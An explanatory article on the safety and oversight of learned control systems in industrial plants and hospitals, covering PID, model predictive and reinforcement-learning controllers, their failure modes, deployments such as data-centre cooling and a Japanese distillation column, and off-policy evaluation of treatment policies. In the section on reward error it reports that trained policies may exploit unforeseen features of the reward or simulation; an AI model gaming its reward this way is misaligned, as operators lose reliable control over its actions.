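# Safety and oversight of machine-learning control systems in hospitals and industrial plants

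## What is a learned control system, and how can it go wrong?

A control system keeps a physical quantity where people want it, such as the temperature of a reactor or the blood glucose of a patient. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule for choosing the system's actions. In a learned controller, a computer fits the rule to data or finds it by trial and error. The result is usually a neural network, a formula with so many adjustable numbers that no one can read it as a list of instructions. Some learned systems already adjust cooling equipment or drug doses, and others advise the people who do. They pose the same problem for hospitals and industrial plants, whose methods for deciding whether to rely on a machine mostly assume that somebody specified what it should do. How far people can rely on a learned system for safety depends partly on how it differs from the controllers it replaces.

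### Holding a tank at two metres

All these controllers work through a feedback loop in which they measure, decide, act and measure again. One example is a controller meant to keep the liquid in a tank at a level of 2 metres. The tank is 4 metres high and has a floor area of 2 square metres. A valve lets in up to 40 litres a second, and a pump downstream draws off what the rest of the plant needs, normally 20 litres a second. Every second, a gauge measures the level, the controller decides how far to open the valve, and the valve moves. The level changes each second by inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area, so with the valve fully open and the pump off, it rises 2 centimetres a second.

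The usual way to hold the level is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes the error e, the target level minus the measured one, and sets the valve opening a to a sum of three terms:

a = kₚ·e + kᵢ·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt

The proportional term opens the valve further as the level falls, but on its own it leaves a lasting error. Suppose the gain kₚ opens the valve fully for an error of one metre. The valve must be half open to match the pump, so the level settles half a metre below target, at 1.5 metres. A higher gain shrinks the error but can make the level swing up and down. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives an example with a slower process, in which raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the lasting error from 50% to 17%, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The integral term removes the lasting error. It keeps growing while any error remains,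 so if the level settles at all, it settles on target. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error changes, and many plants leave it out because it amplifies measurement noise. Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97% of those doing this kind of regulating used PID.

A model predictive controller uses the tank equation to predict the level over, say, the next minute for many possible sequences of valve openings. It picks the sequence with the lowest penalty that stays within the limits. An engineer writes both the penalty (squared error in level, plus a term for valve movement) and the limits (never above 3.8 metres). The controller applies only the first opening, then measures the level and plans again. PID and model predictive control are both conventional, meaning an engineer can point to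 the line that produces a given behaviour.

Reinforcement learning gets to a rule by another road. At each step t the tank is in a state sₜ: the level, the valve position and the current draw-off. The controller takes an action aₜ, a valve opening, and receives a number, the reward r(sₜ, aₜ), for instance minus the squared error in level. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, π(a | s). Training looks for the policy that collects the most reward on average over time:

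maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E means the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A safety limit is a separate condition, g(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0, and g does not appear in the formula above. For the tank, g could be the level minus 4 metres.

Training begins with a policy that opens and shuts the valve more or less at random. The computer runs the policy on a simulated tank, adds up the reward, and slightly adjusts the network's numbers so that actions which did better than expected become more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times. In the *model-free* version, the algorithm learns from samples alone, without building an equation for the tank. It also has to keep trying unusual actions to find out whether they are better, so few people would let it train on a real tank of petrol.

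A learned controller can perform well and still leave a lasting error that PID routinely removes. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated test problems, compares three reinforcement-learning algorithms with a reference model predictive controller on a system of four connected tanks. The best of the three algorithms performed consistently but left one tank's level well off target. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure tracking without a lasting error or guarantee stability. Its appeal is in handling processes that, unlike a single tank, are too complicated or too uncertain for a usable equation.

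### Who acts on the decision

In advisory use, the system recommends a valve opening and an operator decides whether to set it. In closed-loop use, the system moves the valve itself. Many arrangements fall between these two, such as a controller that acts alone within a narrow range and hands over to the operator outside it.

Where the learned part sits matters as much. Engineers describe a plant in layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six other countries, uses the common version of this scheme. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes. The bottom layer contains field devices, such as the gauge and the valve. The next contains local controllers, small rugged computers that run loops like the PID one. The third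 has the displays on which operators watch the process and receive alarms, and the systems that supervise the whole site and store its records are above that. CISA places predictive models in all of these layers, with uses ranging from spotting an anomaly inside a local controller to advising operators based on site-wide data.

A learned controller often sets targets for lower-level control loops instead of operating the valves directly. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Every three minutes, the policy chose which heat sources to run and whether to charge or discharge the heat store. Ordinary local control still sequenced the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C in production),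 the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

An alarm alerts a person when something has passed a limit. An interlock acts by itself. For example, a float switch at 3.6 metres shuts the inlet valve regardless of the controller's output. Interlocks are deliberately simple, and each should have its own sensor.

A hospital ward has the same parts under other names.

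| Part | Tank | Patient on a blood-pressure drug |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Level gauge | Blood-pressure monitor |
| Decide | Controller or operator | Prescriber or dosing algorithm |
| Act | Inlet valve | Infusion pump |
| Warn | High-level alarm | Bedside alarm |
| Stop | Float switch | Hard limit on the pump's rate |

For most drugs, a clinician closes the loop by reading the monitor and adjusting the pump, but some devices do this automatically. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, covers insulin delivery, anaesthesia, ventilators and blood-pressure drugs. It lists algorithm flaws, opaque operation and users' excessive trust among the hazards of automation. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the agency asks manufacturers to discuss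 the subject with it. A patient is also much harder to model than a tank, because no two-line equation describes a patient and the next patient will respond differently.

### Four ways to go wrong

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing hazards through control loops, warns against confusing hazards with their causes. For a tank of petrol, "level above the rim" is a hazard and "valve stuck open" is one cause of it. The faults below are all causes. All but the last can occur without broken equipment, and the last requires only a broken gauge.

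**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Suppose the simulated pump always drew between 10 and 25 litres a second, but the plant then adds a production line and the draw-off rises to 35. The level now falls faster than it did in any training run. The network still produces a valve opening, but its training didn't determine what the opening should be in these conditions, so it may be a poor one. A PID controller tuned for the earlier conditions may respond slowly, but with sensible gains it will open the valve as the level drops. A model predictive controller needs the new draw-off entered into its equation. Changed conditions can therefore cause problems for conventional controllers too, but their failures are easier to foresee.

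Lademann and colleagues note that industrial energy systems change continually, through slow wear, new components and new electricity tariffs, and that each change may require adjusting the simulator and training again. The problem is worse for a policy trained only on past records, because it can favour actions that the people in those records seldom took. For example, a dosing policy trained on one hospital's records has this problem whenever it recommends a dose that the hospital's doctors rarely gave.

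**Reward error** means that the reward leaves out something that matters. If the tank's reward counts only the error in level, the controller can throw the valve fully open and fully shut without penalty, even though this wears out the valve. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) points out that such all-or-nothing action can be optimal when the reward doesn't penalize action, so it need not come from bad training. The same problem occurs on real hardware. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues trained a drone's controller to act more smoothly and cut its power consumption by almost 80%.

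The obvious way to spare valves and dampers is to penalize movement in the reward. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), on heating and ventilation, subtracts a term proportional to |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|, the change in action from one step to the next. But somebody has to choose the size of that penalty, and there is no natural answer to how much extra error is acceptable to reduce valve wear. Too large a penalty makes the controller sluggish. Other omissions from the reward are harder to notice. For the level in a petrol tank, a squared error treats 2 metres too high the same as 2 metres too low, although the first spills petrol and the second only starves the pump. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), which tests reinforcement learning on a simulated industrial process, adds that trained policies may exploit unforeseen features of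 the reward or the simulation, and that checking for this takes a lot of time.

An engineer also writes the cost function for model predictive control, so the same mistake can occur there. Hard limits are set separately, however, so leaving an overflow penalty out of the cost function does less damage. A PID controller has no reward function, and although a badly tuned loop can still wear out a valve, there are only three numbers to adjust.

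**The simulator gap** is the difference between the simulated process and the real one. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) gives a small example using two stacked water tanks. The simulated upper tank could not overflow, but the real one could, sending some of its water into the lower tank and the rest into a container below. A policy trained only in such a simulator gets no practice at handling overflow, the event that matters most for safety.

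At the Darmstadt factory, a learned controller did better than a rule-based one in a careful simulation but worse on the real network. Over 90 simulated days it supplied heat at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller, and kept closer to the required temperature. In three days on the real network it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its shortfall below the required temperature was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Lademann and colleagues had calibrated the simulator on plant data, and over a two-day check it came within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the gas. Apparently a simulator can match these totals and still get wrong the details a policy depends on. The test shows that an advantage in simulation can reverse on a real plant, but it can't settle which controller is better in general, because it covered only three days on one network and the two controllers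 started at different temperatures.

Among conventional controllers, model predictive control performs worse when its equation is wrong, though it adjusts at each new measurement. PID barely uses a model, and its integral term compensates for any steady discrepancy. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that learned controllers can be sensitive to mismatch between the model and the real system. A common remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random during training so that the policy learns to handle many slightly different tanks, but this helps only if the real tank resembles one of them.

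**A faulty or missing measurement** is a problem for every kind of controller, as an accident that involved no machine learning shows. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield depot north of London. The level reading froze at 3:05 in the morning while the petrol kept rising, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain. Three alarms depended on that reading, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable because it needed a padlock to hold a lever in place and nobody at the site knew what the padlock was for. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5:37, and the vapour exploded soon after six. More than 40 people were injured.

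If a gauge freezes at a reading below the target, a PID controller's integral term will keep opening the valve wider. A learned policy may do the same or something else, depending on its training, so somebody has to test how it responds to frozen or absurd readings. Learned controllers also tend to use more measurements, so they have more inputs that can fail. Sometimes a useful input was never available. Each heat store in Darmstadt had three temperature sensors, too few to tell how much heat it held, and the policy received no forecasts of demand or price. It ended up flipping the store between charging and discharging and leaving one of the two generators permanently off, which kept temperatures steady but did not take advantage of hours with low prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the missing forecasts together with the reward weights and the discounting, so one odd behaviour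 can have several of these causes at once.

### Why training gives no guarantee

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the main families of learning methods and the guarantees available for each in closed loop. Several families that learn a model of the process, or work within the structure of predictive control, can come with proofs that the system is stable or stays within limits, given suitable assumptions. For model-free reinforcement learning, the table lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

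Stability means, roughly, that a level near the target stays near it, and in the stronger form returns to it. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy score that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For the tank, the squared error often works. If the score falls at every step from every starting level, the tank must settle. Checking that the score always falls requires an equation that predicts the level after each action, and a bound on that equation's error. Model-free training provides neither the equation nor the bound, only a policy that did well in the states it visited.

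Limits are also hard to enforce because the objective is an average. Suppose that running the tank nearly full earns one extra point a day, because a bigger reserve is useful, and that an overflow loses 1,000 points. If running it nearly full causes one overflow every 2,000 days, the expected loss is half a point a day. That is less than the point gained, so the best policy by this measure is to run the tank nearly full. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable rate of overflows, but not to zero, and it has no effect if no overflow occurs in training. Some versions of reinforcement learning add explicit constraints, but these usually apply to the average too, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

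A control system can be unsafe even if it has stayed within its limit so far. Suppose a tank overflows at 4 metres and its inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close. If the valve is fully open, the pump is off and the level is 3.9 metres, the tank has not overflowed, but it is too late to prevent an overflow because the level will rise another 20 centimetres while the valve closes. To be safe, the system must stay within what control theorists call an invariant set, a region from which some permitted action always keeps the system inside. With the valve fully open and the pump off, that region ends at 3.8 metres. Calculating that level requires the tank's floor area, the flow rate and the valve's closing time, none of which is contained in a reward for good levels.

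A learned policy can be safe even if model-free training gives it no intrinsic guarantee. A PID loop with bad gains can be unstable too, and any proof about a conventional controller is only as good as the model behind it. Engineers can also analyse a learned policy after training, or put a safety filter between it and the valve to change any action that would leave the safe region. But the assurance then comes from the analysis or the filter, and both require the process knowledge that model-free training does not use.

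## Where do learned systems already run plants or guide treatment?

Learned controllers now run the cooling of some data centres, a distillation column in Japan and part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In hospitals, learned systems mostly give advice, and the automatic devices that dose patients still mostly follow rules that engineers wrote. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that built or bought the systems. Companies seldom publicise failures, so the published record probably overstates how well these systems work.

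### Cooling at Google

A data centre's servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe a system that recommended settings for this equipment to the people running it. Engineers trained a set of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would keep the site within its limits.

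On a live site, the system cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced the site's overhead (all the energy that doesn't go into computing) by 15%. If a site uses 10 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, that cut lowers its total from 110 to 108.5. As evidence, Evans and Gao show a graph of one typical day of testing, with the recommendations switched on and then off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 paper on a rival method, notes that later researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

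The operators learned from the advice, for example, that it was better to spread the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the resulting system, which controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud records the sensor readings, and neural networks predict the effect of many combinations of actions on energy use and temperature. Of the combinations that satisfy the safety limits, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The site's own control system checks this choice and carries it out.

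Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before an action takes effect, the software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence, and then the cloud software and the local control system each check the chosen action against their own limits. While the system runs, it monitors continuously for violations, and the cloud and the site stay in constant communication. If the system violates a limit, it switches automatically to a neutral state, and it makes such transfers smoothly to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The site's ordinary rules remain available as a backup, and an operator can override the system at any time. Only the confidence estimate depends on the neural networks, so most of these protections would work the same way with any other controller.

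Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety. At launch, direct control used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline, and after nine months about 30% less. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to the growing supply of data, but the change of season may also have contributed, and a comparison with the historical baseline can't separate the two effects. The system learned, for example, to use winter weather to make colder water than usual.

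Google's controller may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it wasn't predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety, because in both cases the system uses data to estimate what an action will do.

### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of a later trial. Working with Trane, a provider of building controls, the researchers adapted an algorithm similar to Google's for two sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

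Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It began by generating about 100,000 candidate actions, all of which satisfied 59 fixed limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted, for each candidate, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of 24 measured quantities that the building managers wanted to keep within bounds. For an upper limit u, a candidate survived only if

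μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their spread. Suppose the water must stay below 7.2 °C. If the networks predict 7.0 °C on average with a spread of 0.3, the sum is 7.3 and the controller rejects the candidate. From the survivors it normally took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again counting disagreement among the networks as a disadvantage. About 5% of the time it instead tried something promising but less certain, in order to learn. All ten networks learned from the same records, though, so they could agree with one another and still be wrong.

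Early on, the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and the load, because the old rule-based controller had kept many settings constant throughout its records. They still scored well on ordinary measures of accuracy because the settings hardly varied in the test records either. The researchers discovered the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the prediction with what engineers expected, for example that running two chillers at low load wastes energy. They narrowed the networks' inputs and eventually trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the old controller had left about ten times as much data.

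The old controller ran each site by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could act. Control returned to the old controller automatically if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The second case did occur, because the managers had never had to write down their requirements so exactly and some of the limits conflicted. Trane and the researchers could also take back control manually.

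Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, and kept within the managers' limits about as often as the old one. The comparison was fairly demanding, since the engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand. Savings grew during this trial too, and the researchers say additional data, software fixes and autumn weather may have contributed.

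The controller also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated thermometer. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to check compliance with a 45 °F limit, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F and got water at exactly 45 °F. This saved energy, but once a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2 °F above the limit. The networks retrained daily, but this would help only after the recorded data reflected the correction.

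### Data centres since 2025

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on past records and then let it run air-cooling units in a commercial data centre. They used past records because they considered simulators of server rooms too inaccurate and trial and error on a live site unacceptable. In a room with 11 units, the controller sets the fan speed and valve opening of each. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14–21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating limit. The training reward penalises excess temperature but does not rule it out, so the controller could still exceed limits. The team did its fuller comparison of methods on a test rig with 22 servers because violations are unacceptable at a commercial site.

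In data centres that train AI models, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. A PID controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which is three to five minutes late. Phaidra (2026), which sells a reinforcement-learning controller for this purpose, reports that its product reads the racks' power draw instead and responds in under ten seconds. In tests on working clusters, including some belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave, temperature overshoot was 75–80% lower than with well-tuned PID. Some of that gain may come from measuring power and not from learning, since an engineer could also write a controller that reacts to power. CoreWeave is now extending the system across its liquid-cooled fleet.

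Other operators, including Meta, are pursuing the same idea. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), by Meta engineers, describes a way to choose airflow settings. But it is hard to tell how much a typical site would gain. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another facility would save. The industry's best-known benchmark is still the 40% saving Google reported in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

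### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Chemical plants are riskier to control than data centers because a failure can burn or poison people as well as cost money. The longest-running case of learned control in a chemical plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the project began, and the business became ENEOS Materials in 2022.

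The plant has to separate the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. In one column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, day and night, to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam. Sudden changes in weather upset the balance. The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with its ordinary control system and with advanced process control, which uses a process model to set targets for PID loops.

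ENEOS Materials looked for a task that conventional controllers did not handle well. The company did not want to replace them where they worked well, Yoshiro Sakura, one of its managers, told a 2026 conference (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*). The work began in August 2020 with a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Engineers then checked the policy against live data and past operating data, including what it did when problems had occurred. Yokogawa (2022) lists veteran operators' satisfaction with the policy's instructions as one of the criteria. If nobody could explain the policy's behaviour, or its benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

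For the next six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Then the company let the policy move the valves itself, within limits set by fixed rules. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy and return to ordinary control.

The policy ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during those weeks to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The lack of takeovers therefore reflects both the policy's performance and people's willingness to leave it running.

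The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation throughout and 40% less steam than operators had previously used to maintain the level in this column manually. The figure covers only this column, and it doesn't show that the policy would beat a well-designed conventional controller by as much. The company formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems that Sakura attributed to the model.

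All these figures come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Their accounts also leave some doubt about how well one policy copes with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown, but the later case study describes a revised, more stable version that started up after a shutdown in April 2022. These may be different shutdowns, but if they are the same one, part of the year's stability came from engineers updating the policy. When it gave those interviews, the team was still building a new version, which it hoped would hold the level within about 2% of target instead of 5%.

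Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm for a larger task. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where an amine solvent strips these gases from natural gas. The company again started with a simulator, then introduced the controllers in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. In the first results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by around 5%, though the detailed evaluation was not finished.

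Elsewhere in the chemical industry, learned systems often still only give advice. At Evonik's plants in Marl and Antwerp, models trained on more than a million simulations suggest operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the suggestions before adjusting anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after the tool was introduced in late 2024, and says Evonik is working on sending the results directly to the control system. At a Texas refinery, TotalEnergies is piloting a Honeywell system that only issues warnings. It has forecast five potential events, an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Five events are too few to judge the system, and its value will also depend on how often it gives false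 warnings.

### Closed-loop devices in medicine

Some medical devices have run in closed loop for years, but this doesn't require machine learning, and most of them follow engineered rules. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Some ventilators adjust their own settings from measurements of the patient's breathing, and some anaesthesia systems adjust a drug according to its measured effect.

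Conventional automation has well-established benefits for insulin delivery. The usual measure is time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. In a 16-week trial with 101 children, time in range rose from 53% to 67% with a closed-loop system, and from 51% to 55% with a pump and sensor that left more control to people, according to the NHS's summary of *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes*. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, a 36-adult trial of a model predictive controller, found a rise from 61% to 69% and less time with dangerously low glucose.

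Control systems vary widely in how much they use learned components. Those that use them least keep a conventional controller and add software that adapts it to the user. For example, Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues (2022) tested a model predictive controller with weekly adjustments based on data in *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery*.

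A larger step is to add a neural network for one task. People with diabetes normally have to tell their insulin pump when they eat. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) used a network to detect meals from the data and recommend a dose, alongside a model predictive controller. It detected 83.3% of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6% of its detections were false. False detections are hazardous because insulin for a meal nobody ate can push glucose too low.

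Researchers at the University of Virginia replaced the whole controller of an artificial pancreas with a neural network. According to the trial's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the network implements an existing model predictive controller, and both versions are investigational devices. The researchers did not train the network by trial and error. UVA School of Medicine reports in *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* that, in a trial with 15 adults, glucose stayed in range for almost the same share of the time with the network as with the original controller, and the network needed much less computing power. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology centre, called it the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas.

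A network that copies a trusted controller is easier to check, because engineers can compare the two command by command. They did this for a later, far smaller version of the network, which six adults used for a week. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the network's small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin. The other 1% matter more for safety, but the network never deviated when glucose was below 70, where extra insulin is most dangerous. Glucose was in range 67.7% of the time when participants didn't announce their meals. The trial had only six participants and no statistical tests, so it shows only that the approach is feasible.

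Control-IQ, which patients can buy, is separate from this research and does not include the neural network. The same Virginia centre developed it earlier, and the FDA has approved it for people with type 1 diabetes aged two and over, according to UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*.

### Advice on the ward

Most learned systems in hospitals advise clinicians, who decide whether to act. Some warn staff that a patient may be getting worse, some mark suspicious areas on scans, and others suggest drug doses. This advice can still contribute to harm, as reported incidents with surgical navigation systems suggest.

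A good controlled trial has tested machine learning for insulin dosing. Ying and colleagues, whose work Rodrigues and colleagues summarise, randomly assigned hospital patients in China with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes to five days of insulin doses either recommended by a machine-learning system or set by senior endocrinologists. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The difference was 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the system could be slightly worse or clearly better. It met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the doctors by more than a preset margin, with no increase in low glucose or serious adverse events.

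This was a demanding comparison, since many patients never see a senior endocrinologist. But the trial was short and took place on specialist wards, where staff could easily recognise a bad dose. Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management up to July 2026 and found only seven, including this one and the six-person study.

### Why plants have handed over more control

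The difference in authority comes partly from which jobs people were still doing. At Yokkaichi, they were making frequent, tedious adjustments that conventional controllers couldn't handle, and at Google they were carrying out a computer's recommendations by hand. Automating these jobs saved both work and energy. An insulin pump needs adjusting even more often, but conventional algorithms already do that well, and a network that copies one of them mainly saves computing power. Many of the decisions left to doctors are less frequent and allow time for thought. For example, the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system for treating sepsis, recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and each recommendation covers a period of hours.

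Mistakes are also easier to undo in some places than in others. A data centre can go back to its old rules, and its chips slow down to prevent damage if they overheat. Insulin can't be removed once it has been given, so a patient who gets too much needs sugar or another drug to counteract it. This can't be the whole explanation, because gas plants are dangerous too. But a plant already has shutdown systems that work independently of the system controlling the valves, so its owner can hand over routine control and still rely on the shutdown systems in an emergency. Sakura said that at Yokkaichi the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

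Systems also differ in how many cases they have to cover. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa spent 18 months preparing and testing one policy for one column, and Luo and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf algorithm worked without significant changes. A plant owner can afford this work if the savings are large enough, and can measure the savings by switching the controller on and off. A medical device maker needs a controller that also works for new patients, and a test on one patient is weak evidence of how it will work for another.

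However, the two sectors may differ less in practice than they do in formal authority. In the Chinese trial, doctors had the final say over every dose and accepted 98.9% of the system's recommendations. If that rate held in ordinary use, the system would in effect set nearly all the doses.

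## Can a treatment policy be tested on the records of past patients?

The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested could experiment on real chillers, where a bad choice wasted energy or made a building too warm. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that learned this way in a hospital would have to give some patients doses that nobody had reason to think were good, and it might need thousands of patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) point out in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that only a formal trial could justify such a risk.

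Researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate, from records of past treatments and outcomes, how patients would have fared under a different policy. The mathematics is sound, but the records usually contain very few patients whom doctors treated as the policy would, and they omit some of the doctors' reasons for their decisions. The records can therefore help researchers reject a bad policy, but they can't establish that a promising one would help patients.

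### Reweighting the past

The simplest case has a single decision. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 30 of 100 similar patients, and 24 of those 30 survived. A new policy would give the drug to everyone. To estimate its results, a researcher counts each treated patient 1/0.3 = 3.33 times, so that the 30 represent all 100, and leaves out the other 70. The estimate is 24 × 3.33 = 80 survivors per 100. It is right if the 30 were like the other 70, and too high if doctors gave the drug to the healthier patients.

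A hospital stay involves a series of decisions. At decision t the patient is in state sₜ and receives treatment aₜ. Doctors choose that treatment with probability b(aₜ | sₜ), and the new policy would choose it with probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The probability of a whole stay is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each treatment given the patient's state, and the probability of each new state given the treatment. The second kind depends on the patient's body and not on who chose the dose, so it is the same under both policies. Dividing the stay's probability under the policy by its probability under the doctors therefore cancels it, and leaves the weight

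w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

A stay that would be three times as common under the policy counts three times. The importance-sampling estimate of the policy's value is the weighted average of the total reward R over the N stays in the records:

V = (1/N) Σ wᵢRᵢ

This calculation needs no model of how patients respond to drugs, but it depends on two conditions. Doctors must sometimes have chosen each treatment the policy would choose, and the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The second condition almost always fails when nobody knows exactly how the decisions were made, according to Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*.

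Even if both conditions hold, the records may contain almost no usable stays. Suppose a policy is deterministic (it always picks the same treatment in a given state) and doctors chose that treatment 30% of the time. A stay with ten decisions matches the policy throughout with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and every other stay gets a weight of zero. A database of 20,000 stays would therefore contain about 0.1 usable ones on average. If it contained one, that patient's outcome would have a weight of about 170,000. With five decisions per stay, the same database would contain about 49 usable stays, whereas getting 49 with ten decisions would take more than 8 million stays.

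A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This adds some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of rewards that patients received. Researchers compute the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², to see how many stays an estimate effectively depends on. It equals N if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single stay has all the weight.

### The AI Clinician

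The best-known policy evaluated this way is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best balance between them is uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues report developing the system on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and testing it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

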